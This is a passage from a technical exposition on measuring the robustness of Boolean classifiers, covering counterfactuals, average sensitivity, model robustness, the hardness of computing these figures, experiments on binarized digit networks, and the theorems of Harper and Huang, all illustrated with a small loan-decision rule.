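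The second step can't fail. Suppose a sufficient reason for the new decision left out one of the changed features. We could then restore that feature's old value and keep the new decision, so the original set of changes would not have been minimal. The new decision is also always unstable, because undoing any one of the changes reverses it. For example, an applicant who makes only the changes needed to get a loan would lose it again if any one of them were undone.

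Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using sets of boosted trees and small neural networks with 24 hidden neurons. The construction took 2.1 seconds on average for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. For both, the median number of changed features was 1, so at least half of the decisions were unstable. Again, the features were numeric and could move anywhere in their ranges.

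On average, 58% of the features were free for the trees and 17% for the networks. The networks' average rose to 22% when the program first chose a y further from the decision boundary, but about 12% of their counterfactuals still covered only the single instance y. For those, the guarantee added nothing to an ordinary flip.

The number of changed features is only an upper bound on the radius, because the program looks for a set from which it can't remove anything, and that need not be the smallest set. For Luna, it could return {exam, grades}, although changing her hometown alone is enough. In the experiments, DiCE, a popular program that searches for counterfactuals by random sampling, changed fewer features than this program in about 13% of the comparisons on trees. A tester who gets a set of two or more features from either program still has to flip every feature individually before calling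 the decision stable.

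## Measuring a whole model, and the instability no classifier can avoid

A lender choosing between two classifiers needs figures that describe each model as a whole. The simplest is the share of unstable instances, which is 7/8 for the lender's rule because only 000 is stable. *Average sensitivity* is the mean number of critical features per instance. The eight sensitivities add up to 10, so the average is 10/8 = 1.25. *Model robustness*, as Shi and colleagues define it, is the mean robustness radius. The eight radii add up to 9, so the mean is 9/8 = 1.125. All three figures count every row of the table equally.

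Five of the cube's twelve edges join an accepted corner to a rejected one: 001–101, 010–110, 011–111, 100–110 and 100–101. Each of these edges makes a feature critical at both its ends, so the sensitivities add up to 2 × 5 = 10, and the average over the eight corners is 10/8 = 1.25. If a clerk gets one randomly chosen box wrong on a randomly chosen form, the decision changes with probability 5/12, which is the average sensitivity divided by the number of features.

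Restoring the irrelevant address feature changes none of the three figures, because it only duplicates every row. But it lowers the probability that a random error changes the decision, from 5/12 to 5/16. A model can therefore look less error-prone just because its form includes more irrelevant questions.

As with the random forests' average radii, the stable share is at most the model robustness minus 1. For the lender's rule, the share and this limit are both 1/8. Once model robustness reaches 2, the limit is 100%, which any share satisfies, so a report should give the share of unstable instances as well as the average radius.

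In practice, some combinations of features are more common than others. Suppose that 80% of applicants have jobs, 50% are men and 40% own property, and that these features are independent. Then 000 describes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6% of applicants, so 94% of decisions are unstable and the average radius is 1.06. A program can handle such a population by replacing ordinary counting with *weighted model counting*, which Darwiche describes. This method gives each feature value a weight and each instance the product of its values' weights. Weights on single features can't express dependence between features, such as neighbouring pixels tending to have the same colour.

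### Counting instances by their radius

Shi and colleagues compute model robustness by trimming a set with the stability operator S, which keeps only the instances whose neighbours are all in the set. The program starts with all the accepted instances and applies S until none are left, then does the same for the rejected instances. After k rounds, the instances that remain are those with a radius greater than k. For the lender's rule, the counts are:

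| | Accepted instances left | Rejected instances left |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 |
| After one round | 0 | 1 (the applicant at 000) |
| After two rounds | 0 | 0 |

An instance with radius k is in the set for exactly k of these counts, so the counts and the radii have the same sum. That sum is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and dividing it by the eight instances gives a mean radius of 1.125. The first round alone gives the share of unstable instances, since 1 of the 8 remains after it. The last instances to leave the set have the highest radius.

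The published algorithm reaches the same total by finding how many instances have radius exactly k and multiplying that number by k. As printed, it covers only the accepted instances and does not divide the total by 2ⁿ, so a programmer who copies it has to add a second run for the rejected instances and then the division.

With 256 features, the sets are too large to list, so the program stores each one as a compiled diagram. To trim a set, it makes two copies of the diagram for each feature, one with the feature fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at 0, and joins all the copies with AND. An instance satisfies both copies for a feature exactly when it stays in the set whatever that feature's value is. A round with 256 features joins 512 copies, and the resulting diagram can keep growing. Darwiche notes that even with a compiled model, the whole computation is not guaranteed to take polynomial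 time.

Average sensitivity is easier to compute from an OBDD. For each feature, the program compares a copy of the diagram with that feature fixed at 1 to a copy with it fixed at 0, and counts the instances on which they disagree. Under the lender's rule, employment is critical for 3/4 of the instances, and sex and ownership for 1/4 each, so the average sensitivity is 1.25. Each comparison involves only two copies, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the diagram.

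An instance of a non-constant classifier can have radius n, the number of features, although Shi and colleagues argue in a footnote that none can. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who ticks at least one of n boxes (the OR of n features). An applicant who ticks all of them has radius n, because the lender rejects only a form with no ticks. Shi and colleagues assume that an instance with radius n keeps its decision under any set of flips, but it only has to do so for up to n − 1 flips. Their argument does rule out a finite radius above n.

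The algorithm handles this correctly because its last step counts the remaining instances and gives them weight n. A programmer who trusted the footnote and left out that step would get the wrong result for the OR, so the OR is a good test case. With three features, the counts are 7, 4 and 1 for acceptances and 1 for rejections, which add up to 13, so the model robustness is 13/8 = 1.625. Leaving out the last step gives 10/8 = 1.25. For a constant classifier, trimming never removes any instances, so the algorithm gives an average of n instead of infinity.

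### Why the average is harder than one decision

Testing one decision for stability takes n + 1 evaluations, and a single counterexample shows that a radius is small. An average over the whole table has no such short proof. Shi and colleagues show that it is *PP-hard* to decide whether the sum of the accepted instances' radii, divided by 2ⁿ, reaches a given value. PP is the class of problems that can be phrased as asking whether most of a set of possibilities meet a condition. It contains NP, the class for which SAT is the standard problem.

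The lender's rule has the form that the proof uses, "employed AND g", where g is "male OR owner". Flipping employment reverses every acceptance, so each acceptance has radius 1. The radii of the acceptances therefore sum to 3, the number of ways to make g true. Any formula could replace g, so a fast way to compute this sum would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any formula. Counting solutions is the standard example of a hard counting problem.

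Average sensitivity is hard to compute from a formula for a similar reason. If we add the requirement "employed" to g, the new rule's average sensitivity is the share of cases in which g is true plus half the average sensitivity of g. For the lender that is 3/4 + 1/2 = 1.25. Anyone who could quickly compute the average sensitivities of the new rule and of g could subtract half the second from the first to find how often g is true. Computing average sensitivity on an OBDD avoids this difficulty only because someone has already done the work of compiling the model.

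### Two digit networks from 2020

Shi and colleagues ran the algorithm on the two compiled networks described earlier, which distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 2 and differ only in the random values their training started from.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Model robustness | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest radius of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average radius on test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

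The accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but Network 1's model robustness is more than three times as high. This illustrates that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Computing the averages exactly over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images was also a technical achievement. But the networks were tiny even for 2020, so today they are useful as a worked example rather than as evidence about current image classifiers.

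The last row of the table matters more to someone who wants to use the networks. On real digits, Network 1's average radius falls from 11.77 to 4.47, and its advantage over Network 2 shrinks from a factor of 3.3 to 1.7. The results differ because almost every possible image is random static, with about half its pixels white. A thin handwritten 1 might have at most a quarter of its pixels white, and less than one in a quadrillion possible images has so few. Model robustness therefore depends almost entirely on how the networks classify static.

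Network 1 does better on both averages, but the two need not agree. A classifier's decision boundary could be far from all the static but close to every digit. Both averages can also hide unstable decisions. For each digit, Shi and colleagues show a test image that Network 2 reclassifies after a single flip, although the network's average radius on test images is 2.61.

Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, call averaging over all inputs "not practically meaningful" and use the average radius over a sample instead. For ten networks similar in design to those of Shi and colleagues, trained to tell 0 from 1, this average ranged from 1.83 to 7.87. The lowest average implies that at least 17% of that network's sampled decisions are unstable, since an unstable decision has a radius of 1 and a stable one has a radius of at least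 2. The computation took 53 minutes to two hours per network with their own, more compact diagrams.

Their objection to model robustness is reasonable for images, but they define the sample average as if the dataset were drawn uniformly at random from all possible images. If it were, Network 1's average on the test images would have been close to 11.77. A sample average is useful because the sample comes from a different population, which anyone reporting the average has to name. Ji and Darwiche's average radii for random forests, between 1.00 and 1.90, also come from test instances, so they are comparable with the last row of the table and not with model robustness.

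For the loan classifier, averaging over the whole table is easier to defend, because every row could describe a real applicant. The remaining problem is that some rows are more common than others, but weighting the average can correct for this.

### Larger models: exact counts, estimates and samples

Exact counting over all inputs soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues tried to compile binarized networks for handwritten digits over their entire input space. The largest network they compiled had 36 inputs and took about three hours and 153 million diagram nodes, but it classified only 27% of test images correctly, which is too inaccurate for practical use. A network with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. Shi and colleagues handled 256 inputs, probably because none of the neurons in their network had more than nine inputs.

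Counting within a few flips of one image is much more practical. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with networks of 784 inputs by compiling only the images within a chosen Hamming distance of a given image, then counting how many of these the network misclassified. For one such network, with 88% accuracy, 307,721 images lie within two flips of any given image. On average over ten test images, the network misclassified 9.3% of these images and the count took less than six seconds. Results varied widely between the ten test images. For eight of them, no change of up to six pixels led to a wrong class. For an image of a 1, a single flip was enough, and the network misclassified the tenth image before any pixel was flipped.

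Approximate counters are faster than exact ones but return only an estimate. A typical one adds random conditions that each keep about half of the solutions. When few enough remain, it counts them and doubles the count once for every condition it added. The estimate is guaranteed to fall within a chosen tolerance of the true number with a chosen probability. Zhang and colleagues compared their program with NPAQ, an approximate counter for binarized networks, which they set to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time. If the true number is 1,000, the estimate should then usually lie between 556 and 1,800.

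NPAQ's estimates met the tolerance in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%, which Zhang and colleagues note is below the guaranteed 80%. The shortfall is weak evidence against the guarantee, because a tool that was right exactly 80% of the time would do this badly by chance in more than a quarter of such experiments. The wide tolerance is a bigger drawback. For the 784-input network at distance 2, NPAQ's average estimate was 12,083 misclassified images, while the exact average was 28,736. NPAQ also took about 700 times as long as exact compilation, which was faster on all the networks in this comparison. Shi and colleagues still consider approximate counting a promising compromise between scale and the questions it can be used to answer.

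A tester can estimate the share of unstable instances without access to the model's internals by drawing instances at random and running the classifier on each one and its neighbours. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 18,445 independent draws are enough to get within one percentage point of the true share with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on the size of the table. With 256 features, the draws require about 4.7 million evaluations, which take about eight minutes at 10,000 per second.

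This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because a sample gives only an estimate with a margin of error. The margin matters most when instability is rare. If none of the 18,445 sampled instances is unstable, the tester can be 95% confident that the unstable share is below about 0.016%, but with 2²⁵⁶ instances in total, an enormous number could still be unstable. The same evaluations give an estimate of average sensitivity, but with a much wider guaranteed margin, since a single instance can have up to 256 critical features. Estimating the average radius takes more work, because the tester needs a solver or a compiled model to find the radius of each sampled instance.

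A confidence bound applies only to the population the tester sampled. A bound computed from images of random pixels holds only for images of that kind, and one computed from past applications holds for future applicants only if they resemble the past ones.

### How little instability is possible

A tester who finds unstable instances needs to know how many would occur with any classifier. On a complete table, only a constant classifier has none. Any other classifier accepts at least one instance and rejects at least one other. If we turn the accepted instance into the rejected one by flipping one feature at a time, the decision must change at some step, and the instances just before and after that step are both unstable.

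Extending the argument shows that there are at least n + 1 unstable instances. Suppose flipping feature i changes the decision on x, so that x and x⁽ⁱ⁾ are both unstable. Flipping some other feature j in both of them gives two more instances. If these were both stable, each would have the same decision as the instance it came from and the same decision as the other. Then x and x⁽ⁱ⁾ would have the same decision, which they don't. So each of the n − 1 other features adds at least one unstable instance to the original two. A classifier that accepts only when every box is ticked has exactly n + 1 unstable instances, which are the form with every box ticked and the n forms with one box unticked.

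With 256 features, 257 unstable instances are a negligible share of the table. But that classifier rejects practically everything, and the minimum rises as the rarer decision becomes more common. If a classifier accepts a share α of all instances, with α at most 1/2, then

average sensitivity ≥ 2α log₂(1/α)

This is a form of the *edge-isoperimetric inequality* for the cube, which limits how few edges can leave a set of a given size. A short proof measures the information in an accepted instance chosen at random. There are α2ⁿ accepted instances, so specifying one takes n − log₂(1/α) bits. Once all the other features are known, a critical feature carries no information, because only one of its values is compatible with acceptance, while a non-critical feature can take either value and so carries one bit. These amounts can't add up to more than the total information in the instance, so an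 accepted instance has, on average, at most n − log₂(1/α) non-critical features and at least log₂(1/α) critical ones.

Every edge between an accepted instance and a rejected one adds one critical feature to each, so the rejected instances have the same total number of critical features as the accepted ones. Averaging over the whole table gives the bound. If the classifier accepts more than half of the instances, α should be the share it rejects.

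The lender accepts 3/8 of the instances, so the lower bound is about 1.06, and the actual value is 1.25. No other rule that accepts three of the eight instances has a lower value. The three accepted corners of the cube have nine edge-ends. At most two edges can join these corners to each other, which use four of those ends, so at least five edges lead to rejections.

The inequality also means that rare decisions are fragile. If a classifier accepts one instance in a thousand, its acceptances have almost ten critical features on average, whatever rule it uses. Such a figure is therefore not a sign of poor training.

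### Measures that rank models in opposite orders

The three summaries can rank the same models differently. The table compares four rules defined on 101 yes/no features. The first three accept exactly half of all instances.

| Rule | Accepts when | Unstable instances | Average sensitivity | Model robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | the first feature is 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | at least 51 features are 1 | 15.8% | 8.04 | 4.52 |
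| Parity | an odd number of features are 1 | 100% | 101 | 1 |
| Unanimity | all 101 features are 1 | almost 0% | almost 0 | 50.5 |

Majority and parity are *symmetric*: only the number of 1s affects the decision, so exact values are easy to calculate. Under majority, an instance is unstable only if it has 50 or 51 ones. With 50 ones, flipping any of the 51 zeros changes the decision; with 51 ones, flipping any of the ones does. Each unstable instance therefore has 51 critical features, and about 15.8% of instances are unstable, so the average over all instances is about 8.04 critical features. For more complicated symmetric functions, finding exact values is still a research topic. *Sensitivity and Block Sensitivity of Elementary Symmetric Boolean Functions of Arbitrary Degree* (2026) reduces finding the block sensitivity of one family to comparing at most four candidate values.

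The one-feature rule is eight times better than majority by average sensitivity, but much worse by the share of unstable instances, since every decision depends on the same single answer. Which figure matters depends on how the errors arise. If a clerk gets a random box wrong, the one-feature rule changes its decision about 1% of the time and majority about 8%. If an applicant can choose which answer to falsify, they can change the decision on every form under the one-feature rule, but on fewer than one in six under majority.

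Parity scores as well as the one-feature rule on model robustness but far worse on average sensitivity. Unanimity scores by far the best on all three measures, but it gives almost everyone the same decision. A report that uses any of these measures should therefore also state how often the classifier makes each decision.

### Harper's theorem and the average radius

Harper's theorem, which Diochnos and colleagues use to bound error-region robustness, explains why majority does so well on the last measure. The theorem concerns how much a set of the cube's corners grows when every corner within r flips of it is added. Among all sets of a given size, a *Hamming ball*, which contains all the corners within some distance of a central one, grows least. If the size falls between those of two balls, the set that grows least is a ball with part of the next layer added.

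Under majority, the acceptances make up a ball around the form with every box ticked, and the rejections make up a ball around the empty form. Each set therefore has as few members as possible within any given distance of the other. So if a classifier with 101 features accepts exactly half of all instances, at least 15.8% of instances are unstable and its model robustness is at most 4.52. For an even split with n features, the smallest possible unstable share is about 1.6/√n, and the highest possible model robustness is about 0.4√n + 0.5.

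The theorem rules out a classifier that makes both decisions often and still keeps most instances far from the boundary. With 256 features and an even split between the two classes, model robustness can't exceed about 6.9. By the same calculation, Network 1's score of 11.77 is possible only if it assigns one class to fewer than 10% of all possible images. At least part of its lead over Network 2 may therefore come from a strong tendency to give static the same class, which doesn't help it read digits. Network 2's score of 3.62 is compatible with an even split.

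These limits assume that all instances are equally likely. Diochnos and colleagues point out that they don't cover the distributions that real images come from. A classifier can keep nearly all real inputs far from its boundary if those inputs form well-separated groups.

### Huang's theorem and the most sensitive instance

Huang's theorem concerns the worst instance instead of the average. Exactly half of the cube's corners have an even number of 1s, and no two of them are adjacent. Huang proved that any set of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least √n neighbours in the same set.

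Huang assigns +1 or −1 to each edge of the cube and enters these numbers in a matrix with one row and one column per corner. He chooses the signs so that the square of the matrix is n times the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues are √n and −√n, each occurring 2ⁿ⁻¹ times. By a standard theorem, keeping only the rows and columns for a set of more than half the corners leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. That eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of neighbours that any corner has within the set, so some corner has at least √n neighbours in the set.

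We can apply the theorem to a classifier by comparing the classifier with parity, whose output changes along every edge. The instances fall into two groups, those where the classifier agrees with parity and those where it disagrees. If two adjacent instances are in the same group, the classifier's decision must also change between them. The lender agrees with parity on 000, 011 and 111, and disagrees on the other five. Five is more than half of eight, so by the theorem at least one of the five has at least √3 neighbours in the group, which means at least two. Alice is one such instance. Her neighbours in the group are 110 and 101, and the features in which they differ from her are her two critical features.

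The argument works whenever the two groups differ in size, which happens exactly when the classifier has *degree* n. The degree is the largest number of features multiplied together in any term of the classifier's polynomial. With e, m and o for the lender's three features, the polynomial is em + eo − emo, which has degree 3. Any classifier that accepts an odd number of instances has degree n. In general, a classifier's highest sensitivity is at least the square root of its degree.

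The theorem thus implies that every classifier of high degree has at least one instance with many critical features. If a classifier with 256 yes/no features accepts an odd number of instances, at least one instance has 16 or more critical features. The theorem doesn't identify that instance or show whether anyone like it will ever apply. It also doesn't limit the average sensitivity. Unanimity, for example, has an instance with 101 critical features, but its average sensitivity is practically zero.

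Huang's result also connects single flips with larger changes. If no instance has more than s critical features, then no instance has more than s⁴ non-overlapping blocks of features that would each reverse the decision if flipped. When Huang wrote, the largest known number of such blocks was about two thirds of s², so s⁴ may be far too high. The bound doesn't limit the size of the blocks, so it can't replace a calculation of the radius.

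A classifier is *monotone* if raising a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection. As *A study of distributional complexity measures for Boolean functions* (2024) recounts, Nisan showed that the highest sensitivity of a monotone classifier equals its witness complexity, the number of feature values needed to guarantee the decision in the worst case. The lender's rule is monotone, and both numbers are 2. Alice has two critical features, and no applicant's smallest sufficient reason contains more than two values.

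Features with more than two values need a separate theorem. In *Sensitivity and Hamming graphs*, Asensio, Filmus and colleagues (2025) count the adjacent instances that get a different decision, so one feature can count several times. They prove that if every feature has m values, some instance has at least √(degree/(m − 1)) such adjacent instances. Their proof restricts each feature to two values, in a way that keeps enough features relevant, and then applies Huang's theorem. On a form with ten questions and four possible answers to each, the degree can be as high as 30. With that degree, some instance has at least four adjacent instances that get a different decision.

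They also show that a stronger conjecture is false. When features have three or more values, one can divide the instances into m groups of slightly unequal size so that no instance has more than one neighbour in its own group. So Huang's theorem about large sets on the cube has no direct counterpart for such features, though a weaker limit on sensitivity still holds.
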